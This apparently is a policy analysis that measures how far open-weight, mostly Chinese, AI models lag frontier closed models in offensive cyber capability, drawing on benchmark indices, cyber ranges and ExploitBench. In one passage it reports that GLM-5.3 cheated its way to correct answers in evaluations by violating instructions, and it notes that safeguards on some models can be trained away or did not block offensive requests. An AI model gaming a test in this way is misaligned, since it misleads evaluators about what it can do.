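# How long rivals take to match frontier AI models in offensive cyber capability

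## What it means to be some months behind

The most capable AI models can find security flaws in software and write code that uses them to break into computer systems. So far the best models at this have come from American companies, which keep them on servers they control. Other developers, most of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download, and these have matched the American models some months later. Analysts and officials usually sum up the delay as the number of months Chinese AI is behind.

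Much policy rests on that figure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that Washington could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind", particularly in cybersecurity. In July 2026 Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, put China six to eight months behind and argued for cutting its developers off from American computing power. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, urged tighter export controls the same month. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company justified this by saying Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

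None of these figures means much until one knows which capability it refers to, and on which days the count starts and stops.

### Models, flaws and exploits

A model's parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and others can use the model only through the developer's interfaces, if at all. The weights of an open-weight model are public, and anyone can download, run and modify them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains why this matters for security. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently loses these options, because copies circulate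 where nobody can monitor them and users can train away the model's refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing one recent Chinese model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in a program to let an outsider make it do things its makers never intended. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not fixed, so even a fully updated system is vulnerable to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

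ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test, grades exploits by how far the attacker gets. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) list the levels in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The attacker first gets the program to run the faulty code and crash, then gains the ability to read and write the program's memory at will, and then controls which instructions the program runs next. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

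Even that rarely completes an attack. An intruder still has to map the network from the first machine, collect passwords, move to other machines and reach whatever they came for. Testers imitate this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attacks that take many steps. "The Last Ones", a range that both institutes use, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Strictly speaking, each skill has its own lag, because a rival's model might match the best at crashing a program but be well behind at running code on the target, or be good at single exploits but poor at long campaigns.

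### A gap in time and a gap in score

Take some test, and a score *s* on it. Let F(*s*) be the date on which any frontier model first reached *s*, the frontier being the highest capability that any model has shown by a given date. Let C(*s*) be the date on which a rival's model first reached the same score. The capability lag at *s* is then

C(*s*) − F(*s*).

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this subtraction to open-weight models and adds a warning that holds for every such figure: it is the gap at one level of capability, and the best closed model may stand well above that level. In the June 2026 data GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a general index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had got there 3.4 months earlier. But the leader, Claude Fable 5, already stood at 60, and for a score of 60 there was no lag to report, because no open-weight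 model had reached it and the clock was still running.

The time by which one model trails another is different from the gap in their scores on a given day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives both for 3 December 2026, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general index built for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 points, 31 fewer than the best publicly available closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. The gap in time was 93 days, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level on 1 September.

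The gap in scores and the gap in time can change separately. When an American company releases a much stronger model, the score gap widens overnight, but the time gap grows by only the usual one day. A rival that is "three months behind" can therefore score close to the leader if the leader has improved slowly, or far below it if the leader has just made a large jump. UK AISI similarly notes that the catch-up it measured between open-weight models and the closed models of early 2026 does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that followed.

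### Lag at release and standing lag

For each open-weight model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. This is the lag at release. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, the count goes back to 1 September, a lag of 64 days. Counting back from 3 December instead gives 93 days. The count rose by 29 days because no better open-weight model had come out in that time; neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 had changed.

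The second number is the standing lag, the time since the frontier was at the level of the rival's best current model. It grows by a day each day and drops only when the rival releases a better model. People who want the rival to look close will quote the lag at release, which leaves out this growth. Raschka found that the main open-weight models since 2024 had lags at release of roughly two to six months, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

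A little arithmetic connects the two. Suppose that every new rival model is D days behind on the day it comes out, and that a new one comes every R days. Just after a release the standing lag is D. It climbs steadily to D + R, and then the next release pulls it back to D. On an average day it is halfway up the climb:

average standing lag = D + R/2.

Moonshot's own releases supply numbers to try this on. The weights of Kimi K3 came out on 27 July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so R is 100 days. With D at 64, the standing lag would swing between 64 and 164 days and average 114, which is nearly four months for a developer whose models each arrive two months behind. (Other labs released models in that interval. Any of them that beat K3 would make R shorter for open-weight models as a group.)

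The same calculation works looking forward. If the pattern holds, the first rival release good enough to match a new frontier capability will come between D and D + R days after the capability appears, and again D + R/2 days after on average, assuming it appears on an arbitrary day. This reading is more useful for planning around a new capability. It also shows that the lag at release, D, is too low a number to plan with, because it is the shortest wait in the range.

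Irregular releases raise the average further because more days fall within long intervals than short ones. With D held fixed, the average is D + mean(R²) / (2 × mean(R)). For example, intervals of 50 and 150 days add 62.5 days to D, while two intervals of 100 days, which have the same mean, add 50.

Published figures mix the two kinds of lag. UK AISI compares release dates when it reports that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an average standing lag of four months on general capability for January to May 2026. It takes the best open-weight model available on each day of that period and measures back from that day, so its four months is not directly comparable with UK AISI's. If a new model comes out every 100 days, a lag of four months at release means an average standing lag of more than five and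 a half months.

The choice of test matters as much. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, to be level with a December 2025 model in overall capability and a February 2026 model in cyber capability, which are lags of about six months and about four. On the day K3.1 Pro first became available, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that another score from Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm behind Raschka's index, put it at 55, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. On that scale, the lag would be counted from Opus 5.5's release and would come to a different number of days. Raschka's figures of 64 and 93 days also measure general capability rather than hacking. The 2026 cyber estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is longer, at six to seven months.

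### When the clock starts and when it stops

Raschka measures the lag from the day a closed model becomes publicly available to the day a rival's weights do. Both dates are sensible choices, but as he notes, they leave out private models, with which labs may have reached the same scores earlier. There are at least three possible dates for when a capability begins at the frontier, and three for when a rival has it.

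| Event | Who can use the capability from that day | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start: internal possession | The developer's staff, and anyone they let in | Claude Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 |
| Start: restricted release | Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 |
| Start: public release | Any customer, with safeguards on | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 |
| Stop: rival's private model | The rival's staff, and anyone they let in | Moonshot's unreleased version of K3.1 Pro, no public date |
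| Stop: rival's public service | Any customer of the rival | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October 2026 |
| Stop: downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 |

For Mythos Preview, the choice between the two possible start dates changes the lag by 42 days. There is no general release date to use as a third, because Anthropic decided against a general release due to the model's capabilities. Anthropic released the restricted and public versions of a later model at the same time. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as one model under different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to any customer, while Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards leave room for cybersecurity work, is available only to customers in the company's trusted access programmes. A "public release" can therefore make a model available to everyone while restricting much of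 its use for hacking to selected customers.

Other developers have left a shorter gap between launching a model and releasing its weights. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI offered the model through its apps and API immediately and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the day after that deadline. The lag would be 52 days instead of 64 if measured to the date the service launched. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

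The rival's private model is the hardest to date, and it can be stronger than anything the rival publishes. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version the public got solved 81%. (K3 had managed 33.3%.)

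### Two rivals with different lags

A government that can call on its country's AI companies does not have to wait for a model's release. Its lag ends once a company has a good enough model internally, and it may get that model before any capabilities are removed for the public version. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing, but outsiders can only guess how early Chinese agencies get to try unreleased models. A criminal group has no such access and must wait until the model is offered as a service or its weights are published.

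The lag can be much longer for an attacker who needs a model's weights than for one with access to the private model. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic used Fable 5.1 internally for 42 days before releasing it, as it did with Mythos Preview, and that Moonshot ran K3.1 Pro for 42 days before opening its service. Moonshot's first use would then come 52 days after Anthropic's, and that is the lag for a state with access to Moonshot's private model. A criminal who needs the weights would get them 106 days after Anthropic's first use, about twice as long.

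The Chinese state and criminals also draw on different pools of models. The state can use any Chinese model, including those that Chinese companies keep closed. Across all Chinese models, Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A criminal can use open-weight models from any country, including the United States. But on 3 December the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind according to Raschka, so it was no improvement on Kimi.

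Some criminals will not need the weights. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, so a paying customer could have used it for such work from 16 July, eleven days before the weights were available to download. The weights add privacy and the freedom to retrain the model. But anyone using them must also pay for hardware, because K3 is too large for an ordinary desktop computer and has to run on specialised AI chips in the cloud, as McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations interview. A well-funded state can arrange that in advance, but a small gang may not be able to use the weights until some time after their release.

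## Estimates from indices that combine many benchmarks

A lag measured on one test applies to one skill, and most tests stop being useful once the best models solve nearly everything in them. Researchers who want a single figure for hacking ability therefore combine many tests into an index. But few models have results on the same tests, because developers switch benchmarks and publish only some of their scores. A plain average would favour the models that faced easier tasks.

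Item response theory, a method from psychological testing, avoids this problem by estimating every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the simple version that the US government's testers use.

### Ability, difficulty and odds

Call a model's ability θ and a task's difficulty δ. CAISI assumes that the model solves the task with probability

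P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) succeeds half the time. A model's odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). Adding a fixed amount to a model's ability therefore multiplies its odds by the same factor on every task.

CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) by finding the values that best fit a table of how models did on each task. Two models can be compared even if they have no tasks in common, as long as other models link them. If model B has twice model A's odds of success on an old test, and model C has three times B's odds on a new one, then C should have six times A's odds on either test.

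CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, as in chess ratings. A rival 200 points behind the leader has 10^(−200/400), or 0.316, times the leader's odds at any difficulty, but the gap in their success rates depends on how hard the tasks are. On tasks that the leader solves half the time, the leader's odds are 1 and the rival's are 0.316, which is a success rate of 0.316/1.316, or 24%. The rival solves 74% of tasks where the leader solves 90%, and 3.4% where the leader solves 10%.

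Describing each model by a single ability score is a strong assumption. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on ExploitBench, at 41% and 38%. But GPT-5.5 led by 71% to 48% on CTF-Archive, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles that require breaking into a small target to retrieve a hidden string. If all tasks within a test are treated as equally hard, these results correspond to gaps of about 20 and more than 160 index points. An index that combines the tests gives a gap somewhere in between, so any lag estimated from it depends on the mix of tests.

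### Turning points into months

A rival's lag equals its score gap divided by the rate at which the frontier's score rises. If the frontier gains 50 points a month, a rival 200 points back is four months behind. If the frontier gains 100 points a month, the same rival is only two months behind, because the frontier passed the rival's level more recently. The rival's chance of success against any given target is equally low in both cases.

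The division assumes steady progress. CAISI fits a straight line through the frontier models since OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to reason before answering. Actual progress is less even. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave the record on Epoch AI's general index as 169 on 23 October. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174.

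Jumps like that can make a trend line misleading. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. If a Chinese model had matched it five months after its release, that model would have been five months behind Mythos Preview but about two months ahead of the trend line.

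Another advantage of counting from model to model is that it needs only a ranking and release dates, which are more stable than the points themselves. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months and about seven points on its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For early 2026, Edwards and Emberson reported an average lag of four months and a gap of eight points in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). Taken at face value, these figures imply that the frontier's pace slowed from 2.3 points a month to 2. At the earlier pace, eight points would have been about three and a half months. But Epoch re-estimates all its scores as results come in, so a point in one edition is not quite equal to a point in the next. OpenAI's o3, for example, was about six points below GPT-5 in the earlier table and less than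 three points below it in the later one.

### CAISI's placing of GLM-5.2

CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 131 days before GLM-5.2 came out. In overall capability, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December 2025, a lag of 187 days.

The cyber figure is based on four benchmarks: ExploitBench, CTF-Archive, and the older Cybench and CVE-Bench. Cybench, like CTF-Archive, is a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, while CVE-Bench uses flaws in web applications. To show each model at its best, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. Such choices can affect results. On mathematics tests, scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai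 supplied.

The table is still incomplete for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It has no ExploitBench score, and CAISI ran it on only some of the CTF-Archive tasks. Item response theory can estimate the model's ability from the tasks it attempted and predict its results on the rest, which gave 32%. This is a sensible estimate of how V4 Pro would do on more puzzles, but much weaker evidence of how well it writes exploits.

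Contamination is harder to correct for. The tasks in public benchmarks, and often their solutions, circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. In PortBench, a private CAISI software test, models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, against 78% for GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, the scores were 75% and 81%. Converted roughly into CAISI's points, these scores put GLM-5.2 about 280 points behind on the private test and about 60 behind on the public one.

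Memorised answers may not explain all of that, because the two tests involve different tasks. But the current cyber benchmarks are public too, and CAISI reports no private cyber test for comparison. If training on public tasks raised GLM-5.2's cyber scores more than those of its American rivals, 131 days underestimates its lag.

Models can also inflate their scores by cheating during a test, and an index that includes those scores counts the cheating as ability. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular recorded GLM-5.3 violating its instructions in some evaluations, though the model succeeded at multistage attacks in others.

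### Epoch's Cyber ECI

Epoch estimates that GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 16 October 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI had assessed the same model on 17 September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

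The measure is the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch's general index that uses only security tests. When Epoch introduced it in June 2026, it combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. They include UK AISI's puzzles and cyber ranges, CyberGym (1,507 historical flaws), ExploitGym (898 flaws in a browser engine, the Linux kernel and other programs), and 405 Ethereum smart contracts that thieves had robbed. Only one benchmark is explicitly about defence. The index does not cover finding flaws in source code well, because the best models were already close to the maximum score on every test of this that Epoch knew of.

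Epoch had to adjust some of the scores before combining them. ExploitGym asks for arbitrary code execution, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow it, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. A model that succeeds on half of the flaws is then credited with 77%, which raises its odds of success from even to more than three to one. Epoch found that any cap of 50% or higher gave much the same result. It capped CyberGym at 95% because some task descriptions were vague, and suspected that even this was too high.

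An index can completely miss a large difference between models if its benchmarks are too easy for them. Early comparisons put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 close together, partly because both scored near the maximum on the benchmarks then in use. Some testers had also used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners in April. The gap became visible after ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out and testers had tried the April version.

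Missing scores are a bigger problem here than in CAISI's work, because Epoch depends on what others have published. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed one difficult range in three of ten attempts but gave no average score, so Epoch could not use the result. The figures for OpenAI's private puzzles and ranges come from OpenAI's own documents. They help rank OpenAI's models against one another but provide no direct evidence about Chinese models. GLM-5.3's position therefore depends on which tests someone has run on it, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

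Epoch put GLM-5.3 at 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Mythos Preview scored 165, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Epoch describes the result as where closed models were six to seven months "ago", so the lag runs to the date of publication. By then GLM-5.3 had been available to download for about seven weeks, counting from the end of the two-week delay that Axios reported. The table shows the lag with different start and end dates.

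| Closed model and start date | Cyber ECI | Days to GLM-5.3's weights (28 August) | Days to Epoch's publication (16 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, internal use, 24 February | 165 (April version) | 185 | 234 |
| GPT-5.4, public release, 5 March | 157 | 176 | 225 |
| Mythos Preview, restricted release, 7 April | 165 | 143 | 192 |
| GPT-5.5, public release, 23 April | 162 | 127 | 176 |

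GPT-5.4 is slightly below GLM-5.3's level, so the time between their releases is an upper bound on the lag. The first released model at or above 160 was Mythos Preview, which gives a lag at release of 143 days. The lag is 127 days if only models that any customer could use are counted.

Small errors in GLM-5.3's score may not affect the estimate. Any score from 158 to 165 gives the same starting date, 7 April, because Mythos Preview was the first model to reach any of those levels. If the true score were 157, however, the count would start from GPT-5.4 or an earlier model, and the lag at release would be at least 176 days. If it were 166, the first match would be a later model, perhaps Claude Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June and improved modestly on Mythos Preview. The lag at release would then be 80 days.

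Estimating the lag by dividing the score gap by the frontier's rate of improvement would have been much riskier, because that rate varied so much. The cyber frontier rose by eight points in the 33 days between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, and then by six points in roughly the next six months. The 11-point gap between GLM-5.3 and the October leaders would equal a lag of about a month and a half at the spring pace, but most of a year at the later pace.

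### Time horizons for hacking tasks

Another kind of index replaces a task's estimated difficulty with the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is usually defined as the task length at which its success rate is 50%. This approach keeps the logistic curve of item response theory but measures difficulty in units of time, which are easy to understand.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a Lyptus Research study of this kind, based on 291 tasks. The time horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, and every 5.7 months since 2024.

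The Decoder also reports that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. A doubling time and a lag are different quantities, and here they have the same value. If the horizon doubles every T months, then

lag = T × log₂(leader's horizon / rival's horizon),

so the two are equal only when the rival's horizon is exactly half the leader's. With the leader at three hours, the best open models would be at an hour and a half. That is perfectly plausible. It is also possible that somebody carried one number over to the other, and the lag deserves less weight than CAISI's or Epoch's, for which the models and dates are clear.

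The study's more useful finding is that a larger computing budget can lengthen a model's horizon. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress, longer than any of the lags discussed here. A well-funded attacker with an older model could therefore outperform one with a frontier model and a tight budget.

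### Whether the cyber lag is really longer

Epoch estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four months in general capability and six to seven months in cyber, which suggests that open-weight developers find it harder to catch up in hacking than in other skills. In CAISI's results, however, GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber (131 days) than overall (187 days).

Much of the difference between Epoch's figures could come from when the lag was measured. The four-month figure is an average over a whole period, while the cyber figure is for a single day, 16 October, seven weeks after the leading open-weight model came out. Raschka's 95-day lag for Kimi K3, which measures general capability, runs from GPT-5.5's release on 23 April to 27 July. By 16 October that lag had grown to 176 days, unless another open-weight model had overtaken K3. The cyber lag that day, counting only public models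 as Raschka does, was also 176 days, because GPT-5.5 is the reference there too.

The general estimate of four months is also less precise than it looks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* reports a 90% interval of seven to 11 points around the eight-point gap, or three and a half to five and a half months at two points a month.

The sudden jump to Mythos Preview added only 16 days to GLM-5.3's lag, because without it GPT-5.5 would have been the first closed model above GLM-5.3's level. The jump will matter more for later open-weight models, which have to match scores that closed models reached unusually early.

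There is better evidence of a real weakness in cyber skills in late 2025. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November, scored 89.3% on a broad knowledge test, close to GPT-5's 89.8%, but solved 40% of Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. Knowledge tests make the follower look somewhat closer than it is, because all the models score near the top. Kimi also scored below Claude Opus 4, released 168 days earlier, on both cyber benchmarks, so Kimi's cyber lag at release was more than five and a half months.

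By mid-2026 that weakness had at least shrunk. CAISI's 131 days for GLM-5.2 falls within the 127 to 143 days recounted for GLM-5.3, and both fall within the four to seven months that UK AISI found with its own tests. Contamination may explain why CAISI measured a shorter lag in cyber than overall, because the overall index includes the private PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 scored poorly. Running a private cyber benchmark on both countries' models would help settle whether hacking still takes longer to match than other skills.

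CAISI defines the frontier by released models only, and counting unreleased models could move the figures in either direction. According to Epoch AI, the early internal version of Mythos Preview was already very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, which puts it near GLM-5.3's level. Anthropic may therefore have had that level of ability internally by late February, about six months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. But Z.ai also had GLM-5.3 before announcing it in August, and nobody outside the company knows for how long.

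## Head-to-head tests on tasks and simulated networks

An index combines results that different testers obtained in different ways. For a more direct comparison, one team can run open-weight and closed models through the same tasks with the same tools, as UK AISI did in a comparison published in July 2026. AISI's cyber tasks are private, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, so the answers are less likely to be in the models' training data than those of public benchmarks.

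### Seventy short tasks

The institute chose 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It grades each task by the experience a person would need to solve it. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require one to three years of experience in security, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. The tasks include finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking web applications and breaking cryptography. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

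GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable models released four months before it, at all four grades of difficulty. CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, but with public benchmarks. If training on public tasks had raised GLM-5.2's scores much, it should have compared less well on private ones. The agreement is some evidence that CAISI's figure of 131 days is not just a product of contamination.

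The institute compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, interprets the same results as placing V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On that reading, the lag is at least five months and at most about eight, because another closed model may have reached V4 Pro's level between the releases of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

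According to UK AISI, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged frontier models by six to ten months. This figure comes from internal evaluations that the institute has not published in detail. The lag seems to have shortened since then, but the evidence for the recent figure is two models from two companies.

### A 20-hour attack on a simulated network

The short tasks each test one skill, while the 32-step range "The Last Ones" tests whether a model can combine them. The attacker starts with access to a corporate network divided into four sections, and has to explore it and take it over completely. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per run, and the testers count how many steps it completes.

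No model had finished the range before Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 was next, averaging 16.

GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is a little under seven months older. The upper end of UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from this gap. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on the range must therefore be more than seven months, so the published estimate slightly understates it.

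The institute found similar results on its other ranges, but it gives this evidence less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

### Why long attacks stall

GLM-5.2 made about as much progress per token as Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps, and it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It then stalled, while Opus 4.6 kept going. UK AISI cannot tell from these records why. GLM-5.2 may have lacked a hacking skill that the next step required, or it may have had the skill but been unable to stay on track through a long operation.

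The short tasks point towards the second explanation. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on those at every grade, so a difference that appears only in a long attack probably has something to do with its length. There is a precedent among closed models. AISI found that older ones gained little from longer runs because they struggled to keep track of what they had done, recover from failures and plan far ahead. It noticed a change in the frontier models of November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out. GLM-5.2 may have reached that stage seven months later.

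That would not be the only possible reading, however, because the steps come in sequence and one hard step can hold up all the later ones.

The short tasks may also not have tested the skill in question, because only eight of the 70 are at expert level. A stalled run can be misleading. In its first attempts at Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure to complete the range revealed little about its ability to attack industrial ones. Testers could separate the two explanations by starting a fresh run at the step where GLM-5.2 stalled, with the earlier work already done. If GLM-5.2 then solved the step, length was probably the problem.

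Clark thinks the longer lag on the range suggests that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones. He co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the developers of open-weight models. The result from the next open-weight model to attempt the range gives his view only limited support.

### Kimi K3 on the same range

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It solved the whole range in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already solved it, the best of them in six and seven of ten attempts.

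The institutes described K3 as "significantly below" the most recent frontier models. Its score was well below theirs, but K3 trailed the frontier by less time than GLM-5.2 had. Its 17 steps fall between the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged and the 22 that Mythos Preview averaged in April. K3's service opened on 16 July, 100 days after Mythos Preview's restricted release on 7 April. However, the one-step difference between K3 and Opus 4.6 is too small to rely on. If the two were equally good, the lag was 161 days, counted from Opus 4.6's release.

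Both figures are shorter than GLM-5.2's lag of nearly seven months on the same range, even though K3 came out only 30 days after GLM-5.2. How far open-weight models lag in long attacks seems to depend a good deal on which one is newest, rather than being fixed for the whole group.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two solves in ten for GPT-5.5, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the first version. K3 succeeded in one of ten, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is more informative because failed attempts also count toward it.

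The range is also becoming too easy for the best models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete it on average. The range can still show how far behind a weaker model is, but it will soon be unable to rank the leaders.

### ExploitBench

The other half of the Kimi K3 assessment dealt with single flaws. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 flaws reported since 2024 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Chrome. V8 is a difficult target with several layers of protection, which the test leaves on. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws against the version of V8 in use.

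The model receives the vulnerable program, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. ExploitBench therefore measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit and does not measure whether it could have discovered the flaw. In the original test, each model had three runs per flaw, with at most 300 turns per run. A turn is one response from the model, usually with one tool call.

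Sixteen flags record how far the model gets:

| Level | Flags |
|---|---|
| Reaching the faulty code | 2 |
| Triggering the flaw, for example with a crash | 3 |
| Controlling memory inside V8's protective sandbox | 4 |
| Reaching memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| Taking over the program, up to arbitrary code execution | 2 |

The grading software checks each result against fresh random values, so a model cannot earn a flag by claiming success or repeating a stored answer. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captures. The first two levels hold five of the 16 flags, so a model that triggered every flaw in every way but went no further would score 31%.

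CAISI's own assessment and the joint test later in July produced the following scores. The decimals for the joint test come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | CAISI assessment | Joint test | Arbitrary code execution in joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 24.4% | 0 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32.2% | 0 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | – | – |
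| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – | – |
| Leading US models, average | – | 76.2% | 20 of 41 |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the leading models in the last row are unnamed. GLM-5.2's two scores differ by three points, so small differences between the two columns mean little. K3 trails the leaders by 44 points, a gap far too large for such differences to matter.

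The deficit is harder to express in months. Mythos Preview had scored well above K3 by April, so K3 was at least 100 days behind when its service opened. An earlier closed model may have reached 32% before Mythos Preview, which would make the lag longer. The lag for arbitrary code execution could not yet be measured, because K3 had not achieved it on any flaw.

K3's zero in July is less damning than the average of 20 makes it look, because nearly every public model had done about as badly in the spring. In May, Lee and Brumley reported that Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models they tested, only GPT-5.5 had done so, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own coding software. The Decoder raises the possibility that K3 was weak because Moonshot trained it on Claude outputs that contained little advanced hacking. Z.ai's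 next model apparently did much better, scoring 54.4% by the company's own account in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

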